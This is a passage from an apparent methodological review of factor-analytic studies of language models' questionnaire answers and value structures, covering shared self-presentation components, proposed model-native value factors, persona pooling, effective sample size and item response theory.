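Dropping every model that skipped an item can also leave few respondents. Some analysts instead replace each missing answer with the item's average, which keeps the respondents but weakens the correlations. If models skip a random fifth of the items, a true correlation of −0.5 between two items shrinks to −0.4.

The safest method is to keep a second matrix that records only whether each model answered, and to analyse it alongside the ratings. Wachter and colleagues do this in their first stage, and *Behavioral Coherence* reports refusals separately for the same reason.

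### A shared component in 45 questionnaires

The evidence on self-presentation comes from questionnaires that models mostly answered. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, covering personality, emotions, ways of thinking, social attitudes, well-being and values. The models saw one item at a time and had to reply with a single number.

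The team reduced the answers to one dimension in two stages. For each questionnaire, they first ran a factor analysis or principal component analysis and used the loadings on the first factor as weights to add up each model's answers. This gave every model one score per questionnaire. They then standardised the scores and ran a principal component analysis on the table of 50 models and 45 questionnaires.

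The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, far more than the roughly 8% that random numbers in a table of this size would give. The second explained 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value. These included questionnaires meant to measure quite different things, such as empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94), the need for clear-cut answers (0.91) and a tendency to describe oneself too favourably (0.91).

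Explicit refusals are unlikely to explain most of the differences. The team treated unusable replies as missing and replaced them with the item's average when calculating scores, which pulled a model's score towards the middle of the component. Only 3.2% of the entries used for the scores were missing.

#### What the two stages leave out

The 47.1% is a share of the variance in 45 summary scores, not in the models' answers, and the difference is large. Parallel analysis kept more than one dimension in 33 of the 45 questionnaires, but the final analysis used only the first from each. Some of these counts are too high to trust (the method kept 30 dimensions for a personality questionnaire with only 31 complete respondents), but many are modest and plausible.

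The procedure is also biased towards finding a shared response tendency. If the same tendency is the largest source of differences within most questionnaires, it will dominate most of the 45 summaries, which will then correlate strongly. The procedure will have discarded any structure peculiar to one questionnaire, such as a circle of values, before the final step.

That does not make the component an artefact, because a habit appears in the summaries only if it is strong within many questionnaires. But the method can't show that the models differ in little else.

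### What the component measures

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component as partly "experiential self-attribution", meaning how readily a model agrees with statements that it has feelings, bodily sensations or an inner life. They also find a link with social desirability, the tendency to choose answers that people approve of. They tested these interpretations by changing the prompt and having people rate the items.

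#### Answering as a typical human

A model that won't claim feelings of its own can still describe a typical person's. The team therefore repeated all the questionnaires with an instruction to answer as "a prototypical human" and not as an AI. If models differ because some claim experiences and others don't, they should agree more under this instruction, especially on items about experience.

The models did agree more, with the typical variance of an item across models falling by 61%. Some of the largest falls were on items about mental images, inner speech and empathy, but items about persistence and clothes also had large falls. Asking models instead to answer as themselves, using whatever in them corresponds to a human experience, raised the typical variance by about 20%. The first component still explained 41.3% of the variance in the summary scores under that instruction, so it does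 not depend on one exact wording.

Asking every model to imitate the same typical person should make their answers more alike on any subject, so a general fall in variance is not specific evidence for the team's interpretation. The more specific prediction was that items on which disagreement fell more would also lose more of their loading on their questionnaire's first factor. They did, but the relation was weak (rank correlation −0.215 across 1,292 items).

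The team also averaged each model's ratings, giving more weight to items on which disagreement had fallen further. This weighted average correlated at 0.86 with the component. The correlation is less informative than it looks because all the weights are positive and disagreement fell on most items, so the weighted average is close to a plain one. A habit of giving high numbers could produce the same correlation. Comparing it with the correlation for an unweighted average would show how much the choice of items contributes.

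#### Human ratings of the items

In a more direct test, three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties without knowing the hypothesis or seeing any model's answers. For 289 of these items, the team could calculate how strongly models' answers correlated with the component, and they tested which properties predicted that correlation.

| Property of the item | Correlation with the item's link to the component | Effect with all six properties in one regression |
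|---|---|---|
| Describes inner life | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Describes observable behaviour | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| States a belief about others or the world | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Depends on human circumstances | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Pleasant rather than unpleasant | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| Socially desirable | −0.39 | −0.41 |

Only inner life and social desirability had effects clearly different from zero in the regression, and social desirability had the larger effect. Models at the high end of the component therefore tend to give higher ratings to items about inner experience and items that make the respondent look bad.

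Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variance in the items' links to the component. The remaining variance, almost four fifths, is either noise or due to something the students did not rate. These figures describe differences between items, so they don't show how much of the difference between models self-presentation explains.

Some of the noise may come from the direction of the answer scales. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, including "How I dress is important to me." In the original questionnaire, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the study kept this order, the negative correlations mean that models high on the component agree with these items more than other models do. Correcting the direction could then strengthen or weaken the link with inner life, and would make the component look more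 like a general readiness to agree with descriptions of a person.

#### Strong and flat profiles again

The link with social desirability also fits the explanation that models share a profile and differ in how strongly they express it. Suppose all models lean towards the approved answers, but some give ratings closer to the middle. Those models will rate undesirable items higher and desirable items lower than the others do, which is the pattern at the high end of the component.

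The positions of individual models are consistent with this. Command R7B, a small model from 2024, had the highest score (8.05), and GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest (−10.34). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Differences this large within one company also count against the idea that the component reflects company policy on whether models may claim feelings. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that later training may produce the component, but they doubt that developers aim for it, because scores vary within companies.

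Flat profiles alone would not explain why items about inner life still follow the component after the regression accounts for social desirability. Both explanations may be partly right.

### How the value questionnaires behave

The 45 questionnaires include a 30-item version of the Schwartz Value Survey and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity. The table compares the internal structure of these two with that of several others. The last column gives the average squared loading on the first factor, which is approximately the share of variance that factor explains when the factors are nearly uncorrelated.

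| Questionnaire | Models with complete answers | Dimensions kept | First factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz values | 35 | 3 | 20.2% |
| Moral Foundations | 34 | 2 | 23.5% |
| Individualism and collectivism | 38 | 3 | 14.8% |
| Protestant work ethic | 40 | 4 | 12.0% |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 31 | 3 | 19.7% |
| Social dominance orientation | 39 | 1 | 33.8% |
| Depression, anxiety and stress | 40 | 1 | 55.7% |
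| Beck Anxiety Inventory | 41 | 1 | 59.9% |
| Gavagai | 45 | 2 | 27.9% |

Questionnaires about distress come close to measuring one thing in models. The self-presentation view predicts this, because nearly all their items ask about unpleasant feelings. Most of the value questionnaires are further from measuring one thing. Even if the shared component matched the first Schwartz factor exactly, it would account for only about a fifth of the differences in the Schwartz answers, or somewhat more if the three factors correlate. The dimensions that the two-stage method discards therefore matter especially for values.

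The Gavagai questionnaire has eight items about a meaningless word. Psychologists created it to study how people's answers can look orderly even when the questions measure nothing. In models, its first factor is larger than that of either the Schwartz survey or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the number of items differs, but a first factor of this size doesn't prove that a questionnaire measures values.

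The paper reports the shared component's correlation with six named questionnaires, none of them about values, and leaves the full list to its data repository. The printed results therefore do not establish how strongly the value questionnaires correlate with the component. There is some evidence that self-presentation affects individual value items. Two Schwartz items were among the 20 on which disagreement fell most when models were instructed to answer as a typical human. Variance across models fell by a factor of 16 for "I seek out pleasure in life" and by a factor of 13 for "I value my creativity and individuality".

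These items belong to Hedonism and Self-Direction, which are on or near the openness side of Schwartz's circle. Conformity and Tradition are more about conduct, which a model can endorse without claiming to feel anything. Models that are reluctant to claim experiences could therefore rate pleasure and excitement lower but obedience the same. The result would look like a factor of openness against conservation, although it came from how models describe themselves. Subtracting a model's average rating would not remove this effect, because the reluctance lowers some ratings more than others.

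### Refusal, self-presentation and helpfulness

Refusal and self-presentation might reflect the same tendency, since training a model to be cautious could lead it both to decline risky requests and to deny having feelings. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, 7.1% of replies were unusable under the neutral instruction, but only 3.1% were unusable when models answered as a typical human. This is a small hint of a connection, because it suggests that some models fail to give a number because they won't describe themselves, though unusable replies also include simple formatting errors.

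No published study appears to have measured both habits in the same models and correlated them. This would be easy, since more than a dozen models were tested in both this study and the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. A strong correlation between refusal strictness and the questionnaire component would support the view that the two are one habit, while a weak one would mean that response tendencies themselves need at least two dimensions.

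It is also unclear whether helpfulness is a separate factor. None of these studies isolates one, even though developers train assistants to be helpful as well as harmless. The closest measure in the safety benchmarks is OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests. It loads negatively on refusal strictness, so helpfulness appears only as the opposite of refusing.

The lack of a separate helpfulness factor may result from the choice of tests. A model can be unhelpful without refusing, for example by giving a vague answer or ignoring part of the request, and OR-Bench-Hard is not designed to detect that. To find a separate factor, researchers would need several tests of how well and how readily models help with requests that there is no reason to refuse. They would also need to measure ability, because a model that can't do a task will look unhelpful however readily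 it attempts it.

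## The view that models have several value factors of their own

Schwartz derived his ten values from what people need as individuals and as members of groups. A language model has no body or place in a community to protect. Developers train it to predict text and then to give replies that people rate well. Its values might therefore differ along dimensions that matter little in Schwartz's theory, such as accuracy or usefulness to the user. Researchers who take this view look for the dimensions in text that models write, much as psychologists derived personality traits from the words people use to describe each other.

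Supporters of this view can accept that models learn from human text how human values fit together, but they argue that later training rearranges what a model has learned.

### Human questionnaires in models

Part of the support comes from questionnaires that lose their usual structure when models answer them. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as 100 different personas. When people answer it, the items form five clear blocks, one for each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion. These blocks did not appear in any model's answers. In a separate test, the models tended to agree both with statements such as "I am extraverted" and with their opposites, although GPT-4 did so no more than some people do.

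Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, similarly found that none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour in a questionnaire.

These failures show that a human structure can disappear from models' answers, but not that several new factors replace it. Sometimes models' answers have fewer dimensions than people's. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), models answered questionnaires about work in place of human respondents. The first eigenvalue typically accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 28% in people's. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) also reports that scales that are distinct in people's answers collapsed into a single direction in models' answers.

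The evidence on values depends on whether researchers measure models' ratings or their text generation. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that items from established questionnaires, including the PVQ, cluster by value when models rate them, but that the probabilities with which the same models generate text show no such clustering. Models can usually tell from an item's wording what it is meant to measure, so the clustering in their ratings may reflect recognition of the questionnaire, which is a reason to study free text instead.

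Zhang and colleagues offer a different kind of support, finding that most of their models were further from the closest country's value profile than any two countries were from each other. But about 92% of that gap (measured as a squared distance) came from the average profile, which does not reveal the dimensions along which models differ.

### ValueLex, an early attempt

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, asked more than 30 models for the words that best describe their values. They varied the sampling settings to get 525 "respondents" and used 15 wordings of the question. The models produced 43,884 words, which came down to 197 distinct value terms. The team's method, ValueLex, used factor analysis to group words that tended to appear in the same responses, then refined the groups by similarity of meaning. A language model named the three resulting dimensions:

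- **Competence:** accuracy, efficiency, being helpful and informative
- **Character:** empathy, kindness, altruism
- **Integrity:** fairness, transparency, confidentiality

Biedma and colleagues also applied the method to models trained only to predict text. These models produced a wider range of words, 564 in all, which yielded four dimensions that resembled Schwartz's higher-order groups. One version of Llama listed family, happiness, money, health and religion among its values, whereas Tulu 2, which had further training, listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect.

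This contrast is the most direct evidence that later training changes the structure, but it has another possible explanation. A model without later training continues the text it is given, so its response to "List your values:" may describe the values of a plausible human author.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, argue that ValueLex's direct questions invite socially approved answers and miss some values. They found no match for Achievement, Self-Direction or Hedonism among the ValueLex words, by their measure of similarity. They also argue that changing the sampling settings does little to create respondents with different values.

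Ye and colleagues' main objection is that words which appear together in a list need not express related values. A model that has already written "fairness" may leave out "justice" to avoid repetition, which makes two closely related words look unrelated or even opposed. To test the method, they matched each ValueLex word to one of Schwartz's values and calculated how often the values appeared together. Apart from Achievement and Power, the results mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle. But this counts against ValueLex only if models' values form that circle, which Biedma and colleagues deny. The argument about repetition is stronger because it does not depend on Schwartz's theory.

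A later platform, *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), adopted the three ValueLex dimensions for evaluating models. At least two of the ValueLex researchers, Xiaoyuan Yi and Maosong Sun, also worked on the platform, so its adoption of the dimensions is not independent support for them.

### From model text to five factors

Ye and colleagues also began with value words, but they scored each model on every word instead of counting which words appeared together. Their method has five steps:

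1. **Collect text.** They combined four collections of model output, including answers to requests for advice and the ValueLex words.
2. **Find the values.** One language model broke the answers into short statements that express a value, such as encouragement to take a challenging course. Another named the values behind each statement. This gave 1,183 distinct value words.
3. **Filter the words.** They removed near-duplicates and kept the more frequent word of each pair, which left 123.
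4. **Score the models.** They generated one question for each word, usually a dilemma on which a user wants advice. They put all 123 questions to 33 models under 21 prompts each. A scoring model then judged how far the answers supported each of the 123 values.
5. **Extract components.** They ran a principal component analysis on the table of 693 rows (33 models times 21 prompts) and 123 values.

One of the 21 prompts was a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. The other 20 were value anchors adapted from Rozen and colleagues, 19 for Schwartz's refined values and one for animal welfare. The 693 respondents are therefore far from independent.

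The plot of eigenvalues flattened at the fifth or sixth component, and the team kept five because they were reliable. The team then dropped values that made the pattern of loadings less clear, leaving 92 of the 123.

| Factor | Values | Sample loadings | Reliability | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity 0.89, empathy 0.89, teamwork 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
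| Risk-Taking | 24 | challenge 0.81, boldness 0.80, stability −0.70 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | realism 0.71, order 0.69, responsibility 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | confidence 0.60, impact 0.53, achievement 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity 0.71, evidence-based 0.65, logic 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The reliability figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items gives the same ranking of respondents. All five factors pass the usual minimum of 0.7. Alpha also rises with the number of items:

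α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. The last column of the table gives r, calculated from this formula. Rationality has the lowest alpha but the highest average correlation, so its alpha is low because it has only four values. Social Responsibility has a very high alpha largely because it has 43 values.

The factor names are interpretations, and one is doubtful. The value "rule-following" loads only 0.45 on the third factor, called Rule-Following, well below realism, order, prudence and efficiency. "Conformity" loads on a different factor, Risk-Taking, at −0.67. A name such as "prudence" or "conscientiousness" might describe the third factor better.

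### How different the factors are from Schwartz's

Ye and colleagues also scored the same respondents on Schwartz's ten values. The table gives the two highest and two lowest correlations for each factor.

| Factor | Highest correlations | Lowest correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | Benevolence 0.65, Universalism 0.41 | Power −0.35, Hedonism −0.30 |
| Risk-Taking | Self-Direction 0.60, Stimulation 0.58 | Security −0.78, Conformity −0.72 |
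| Rule-Following | Security 0.62, Conformity 0.42 | Self-Direction −0.36, Hedonism −0.32 |
| Self-Competence | Achievement 0.66, Stimulation 0.31 | Conformity −0.13, Tradition −0.06 |
| Rationality | Universalism 0.47, Security 0.21 | Hedonism −0.27, Tradition −0.11 |

Risk-Taking is close to Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Social Responsibility resembles the opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, though less closely, since it is almost unrelated to Achievement. Only Rationality, the smallest of the five factors, has no obvious counterpart. The system therefore looks more like a revision of Schwartz's scheme than a replacement.

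The resemblance may come partly from prompting the models to hold Schwartz's values. When 44 models answered *Value Portrait* without personas, their openness and conservation scores were not opposed.

### The confirmatory comparison

To compare the two systems directly, Ye and colleagues ran a confirmatory factor analysis of each.

| Value system | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |
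| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Usual standard | at least 0.95 | below 0.06 |

None of the three comes near the usual standard of fit. The five factors have the best CFI but the worst RMSEA, so the ranking depends on the index. The team also reports a better BIC for the five factors, but BIC values can be compared fairly only when they come from the same data. The team tested the five factors on half of the data and Schwartz's systems on all of it.

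Factors can be stable even when they fit the data poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a CFI of only 0.53 in a strict confirmatory analysis of models' descriptions of their own habits, but the factors were almost identical in two separate sets of runs. With dozens of items, many small correlations that the factors don't explain can add up to a large misfit.

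The comparison also favours the five factors in how it assigns values to groups. The team derived the groups for their own system from one half of the data and tested them on the other. They used an embedding model to assign each value word to the Schwartz value closest in meaning. If the embedding model put a word in the wrong group, Schwartz's system would fit worse even if his theory were right. Testing on the second half is also a weak check if the team split the rows at random, because nearly every language model would then appear in both halves under different prompts.

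The figure of 0.23 for the ten values is suspiciously low. The ten values mostly subdivide the four groups, so if the factors can correlate freely, ten factors can reproduce nearly everything that four can and should fit about as well or better. The fall from 0.56 to 0.23 suggests a problem with the assignment of words or with the estimation, and is weak evidence about whether models distinguish ten values.

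More basically, this kind of analysis does not test Schwartz's main claim, which is about the order of values around a circle. It allows each value word to load on only one factor, whereas many values on a circle load on two. The comparison can show only that one set of clusters fits better than another.

### A circle among the five factors

Ye and colleagues fit Browne's circular model to their own five factors. The model placed Social Responsibility near Rule-Following, and Risk-Taking opposite Rule-Following. They conclude that the factors form a circumplex, which conflicts with Biedma and colleagues' claim that the value dimensions of models do not inherently oppose each other.

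The evidence for a full circle is weak. A circle needs at least two clear oppositions, but only Risk-Taking and Rule-Following are clearly opposed, with a correlation of −0.55. No other pair of factors correlates below −0.15.

Five factors are also too few for a demanding test of the circle. They give only 15 numbers to fit, ten correlations and five variances. Even with a single cosine term, the least restricted form of Browne's model estimates 15 quantities: four angles, five scale factors, five amounts of noise and one cosine weight. It can therefore match almost any five variables unless the analyst fixes some of these quantities in advance. Ye and colleagues report no fit index for the circle.

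### Predicting safety

A set of dimensions might be useful even if its statistical fit is poor, so Ye and colleagues tested whether value scores predict which of two models is safer, as measured by the SALAD-Bench benchmark. A linear formula identified the safer model 87% of the time using the five factors, 81% using Schwartz's four groups and 74% using the ten values. Higher scores on Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality were associated with greater safety, and higher scores on Risk-Taking and Self-Competence with less.

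The differences are small compared with their margins of 9, 15 and 16 percentage points. The team's published safety scores cover only 17 models, and with so few, a formula with ten inputs can easily do worse than one with five because it fits chance patterns in the sample.

The formula's inputs also partly overlap with what it predicts, because the team measured the models' values from their responses to SALAD-Bench's own prompts. A model that refuses a harmful request gets credit for safety, and its refusal may also be scored as favouring rules and responsibility. The prediction could then work because both scores reflect refusal.

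In another test, the team used each value system as a target for training a model. The five factors gave slightly better scores than Schwartz's ten values for harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40) and helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13). The team reports no margins of error, so these small differences may be due to chance.

### Could the scoring model create the factors?

A language model called ValueLlama, not a person, scored the answers behind the five factors. It applies a method that Ye, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. Its judgments match those of psychologists about 90% of the time on values that were not in its training data.

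That accuracy is reassuring for single judgments, but factor analysis uses correlations between scores, and the method can create correlations even when each judgment is accurate. The team scored every value from all of a respondent's answers. If an answer advises sharing work fairly, the scoring model may reasonably count it in favour of equity, equality, teamwork and justice, so one answer raises all four scores together.

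If half of the variance in each score comes from sentences that count towards all four values, and the other half is unrelated across the values, the scores will correlate at 0.5 and a single factor with loadings of 0.71 will account for the correlations. The respondents may still differ in how often they write such sentences. But the grouping of the values would come from how ValueLlama maps words to values, just as the circle that Pellert and colleagues found in embeddings came from the meaning of the items.

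A second risk is that style affects the scoring model's results. Contreras asked 151 people and three language models to rate replies from 25 models. The language models' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. If ValueLlama also detects more values in longer or more thorough answers, scores for many values will rise together. That might partly explain why Social Responsibility includes 43 values as different as equity, accuracy and work-life balance.

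Ye and colleagues compared scores from two sets of prompts, one designed to reveal values and the other to provoke harmful answers. Each model's five scores correlated at 0.87 on average between the two sets. This shows that a model's profile is fairly stable, although the same scoring method produced both sets of scores. It does not show that the values would group into the same five factors.

Researchers could run better checks using the existing answers. They could score each value from a different set of questions, so that no sentence counts towards two values. They could also repeat the analysis with another scoring model or with human ratings of a sample. If the five factors still appeared, the scoring model would be a much less likely explanation for them.

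### Evidence from newer models

The newest of the 33 models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, date from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the analysis on later models. Developers have since changed their training methods, so the five factors may not describe current models even if they described the 2024 models well.

Studies of newer models do find several factors, but in habits of behaviour and style, not in values. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models are known to do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing borderline requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The analysis of the 240 direct self-ratings gave five factors:

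- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment
- **Guardedness:** refusing ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** being original and opinionated
- **Verbosity:** adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help

These factors are more robust than those of Ye and colleagues in one respect. They reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras reduced the data to one row per model, and most held up when he left out each developer's models in turn. They were also distinct from the Big Five. But the models' self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the original items.

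Two studies looked for factors in models' behaviour rather than their questionnaire answers. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found six factors in records of models carrying out tasks, including how much a model deliberates before it acts and how often it uses words like "always" and "never". *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) made 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, by training or prompting, and measured 19 traits. The same three factors appeared in all three sets of variants. Their similarity across sets was at least 0.92, where 1 means the loadings are proportional. Random data seldom exceeded 0.58.

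These results make it more plausible that models differ along several dimensions of their own. They do not support any particular list of value factors, because each study measured different things. A factor like Rationality can appear only if the items include several words about logic and evidence, and Schwartz's questionnaires have hardly any.

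## Whether the respondents are models, personas or repeated runs

In some studies, each row of the response matrix is a different language model. In others, each row is a persona that a model plays, or one run of a repeated prompt. A factor is an axis along which the rows differ, so changing the rows can change the factors even if the items stay the same.

| Study | Rows in one analysis | Distinct models | Main result |
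|---|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 | 50 | one large shared component |
| Rozen and colleagues | 300 | 1 | a circle, when prompts state a value |
| Ye and colleagues | 693 | 33 | five value factors |

### What each kind of row can answer

If each row is a different model, a factor describes how models differ. For example, it might show that models that rate care higher also rate wealth lower. Someone choosing between models needs this kind of result.

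If each row is a persona played by one model, a factor describes how that model changes its answers when it plays different people, so the result is specific to that model. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models each invent up to 1,000 students and answer a 44-item questionnaire about learning on their behalf. Parallel analysis kept four factors for Gemini 2 Flash, five for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large, six for GPT-4o and seven for Llama 3.1 8B. Each analysis had more than 600 rows, so a shortage of rows is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

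If each row is a repeated run of one prompt, the rows differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) separates this variation from the differences between personas:

answer = average for the question + stable difference of the persona + variation between repeated calls

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between personas. It is 1 if a persona gets the same answer on every call, and 0 if the personas have no stable differences.

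If a researcher repeats a questionnaire with an unchanged prompt and sends each item in a separate call, the answers in each run are independent draws, so any correlation between items across runs is due to chance. Items can correlate beyond chance only if the model answers several of them in one conversation, where an early answer can influence later ones.

Repeated runs make each model's row of data more precise. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were reproducible enough to identify which model had given them, but the repeated runs did not increase the number of profiles beyond nine.

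### How pooling misleads

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. An analyst who pooled many people's typing sessions in one table could find either pattern, or none.

The same can happen with values. Suppose that two values correlate at +0.8 between models, and at −0.6 within each model as it changes persona. If both values have the same split of variance, the correlation in the pooled table is

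pooled correlation = B × (+0.8) + (1 − B) × (−0.6)

where B is the share of variance that lies between models.

| Share of variance between models | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| 80% | +0.52 |
| 50% | +0.10 |
| 20% | −0.32 |

If the variance were split equally between and within models, the analyst would conclude that the two values are almost unrelated, which is wrong for both models and personas. The researcher also partly controls this split, because more extreme persona prompts increase the variance within models.

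The correlation between Security and Self-Direction may depend on whether the respondents are models or personas. The two values correlated at 0.60 across the 44 models in *Value Portrait*, but they are opposites on Schwartz's circle, and personas with stated values tend to follow that circle.

Pooling can also change the number of factors. Suppose models differ only in how strongly they express a shared profile, while personas differ only in openness versus conservation. The pooled table will have two factors, although each group has only one.

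The remedy is to analyse differences between models and differences between personas separately. Subtracting each model's average from its rows leaves the differences between personas, and a table with one row per model shows the differences between models. Multilevel factor analysis estimates both factor structures at once. Ye and colleagues could do this with their existing scores, which include 21 rows for each of 33 models.

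### How much information dependent rows contain

Rows from the same model resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated rows. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

effective rows = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per model, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, now with models as the groups. In Ye and colleagues' data, n is 693 and m is 21. If ρ were 0.5, the divisor would be 11, and the 693 rows would be equivalent to about 63 independent rows.

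Adding more personas per model would add little information. As the number of personas m grows, each model's contribution approaches that of 1/ρ independent rows, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two rows per model, so a thousand personas for each of the 33 models would give 33,000 rows with about as much information as 66 independent ones.

This formula is only a rough guide for factor analysis, because it applies to the precision of an average, whereas factor analysis uses correlations. For two values that are truly unrelated, the divisor for their correlation is 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their intraclass correlations, so the divisor varies between pairs of values. If both intraclass correlations are 0.5, the divisor is 6, which gives about 116 effective rows instead of 63.

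The effective number of respondents also depends on the factor. Ye and colleagues gave the same 21 prompts to all 33 models, so the effective number is 33 for a factor that separates models, however many prompts each model receives, and 21 for a factor that separates personas.

Treating grouped rows as independent makes chance patterns look real. If the 123 values in that study were unrelated and the 693 rows were independent, the largest eigenvalue would be about 2.0. If the rows instead formed 33 groups of 21 with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it would be about 5.0. A parallel analysis based on independent random rows would therefore set its cutoff much too low and keep several components that reflect only chance.

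#### Related models

Distinct models are not independent respondents either. Many share a base model (the network after the first stage of training), and developers often reuse data and training methods from one release to the next. Stewart and colleagues describe their 81 models as a convenience sample clustered by developer, and warn that this clustering may have inflated the differences they found between OpenAI and Anthropic. If the intraclass correlation within developers were 0.5, their 21 OpenAI models would provide only as much information as about 1.9 independent ones.

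Related models can also differ widely, so a researcher should estimate the intraclass correlation rather than assume it. On the shared component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34. In that case, grouping by developer would overstate the dependence. But two models with different scores on one component can still answer alike in many small ways, and these similarities can form a minor factor that reflects only which family a model belongs to.

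Preston Botter, one of Stewart's co-authors, lists eight open problems in *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026). Stewart and colleagues cite three as reasons to keep their analysis simple. Two concern rating scales. It is unclear whether an item response model can recover the thresholds between answers when language models rarely use some answers and come from shared lineages, and predicting hidden answers well is not enough to show that it can. The third concerns comparing developers item by item, which requires reliable estimates for each small group of related models. Stewart and colleagues add that simpler methods have these problems too.

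The problem with thresholds matters for the PVQ, where each item has five. If every model answers 5 or 6 to an item about caring for others, the answers contain almost no information about that item's four lower thresholds.

### When items outnumber models

Studies of language models often have many more items than respondents, the reverse of what is usual in psychology. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), for example, collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 benchmark items.

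Loadings become unstable when so many correlations are estimated from so few respondents. With 81 models, two unrelated items will correlate beyond ±0.22 about 5% of the time. The 398 items that Stewart and colleagues analysed form 79,003 pairs, so almost 4,000 pairs would exceed that threshold by chance even if no items were related.

In an extreme case from the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, only two models gave a valid answer to every item of COPE, a questionnaire about coping with stress. The team dropped the 30 items on which these two agreed. With only two respondents, every remaining item correlates with every other at exactly +1 or −1, so one component explains all the variance, whatever the items are about. The team ran 135 analyses, each of one questionnaire under one instruction, and four of them had fewer than five models with complete answers. The team acknowledges that this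 makes the loadings less stable.

#### Discriminations without a limit

In item response models, a shortage of respondents can push an item's discrimination towards infinity. Suppose four models have positions of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on a factor, and an item has a difficulty of 0. The lower two models answer no and the upper two answer yes. The two-parameter model gives these answers the following probability:

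| Discrimination | Probability of the four answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 0.9999 |

When an item splits the respondents perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so no finite slope is best. Perfect splits are more common with a few dozen respondents than with hundreds, where some would almost certainly fall on the wrong side and limit the slope. Factor analysis has the same problem when a loading reaches 1, because converting it to a discrimination requires dividing by zero.

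Software avoids the problem by capping the estimate or using a prior that gives very large values a low probability. The published discrimination of such an item then depends mainly on the cap or prior.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well item response models work in such cases. They simulated response matrices based on six benchmarks and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable estimates of item properties and unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods compared.

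#### How many respondents are enough

Simulations of factor analysis do not support a single minimum number of respondents. *Adaptation and validation of the patient assessment of chronic illness care* cites a 1999 study by MacCallum and colleagues in which 60 respondents and 20 variables were enough to recover the true factors perfectly. *How do we measure attention?* reviews related work and concludes that fewer respondents are needed when the factors explain more of each item's variance and each factor has more items.

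By that standard, the PVQ-RR is poorly suited to finding nineteen values among models, because it has only three items per value. Schwartz's four higher-order groups have about fourteen items each, so a few dozen independent models might be enough to detect them if the loadings are high.

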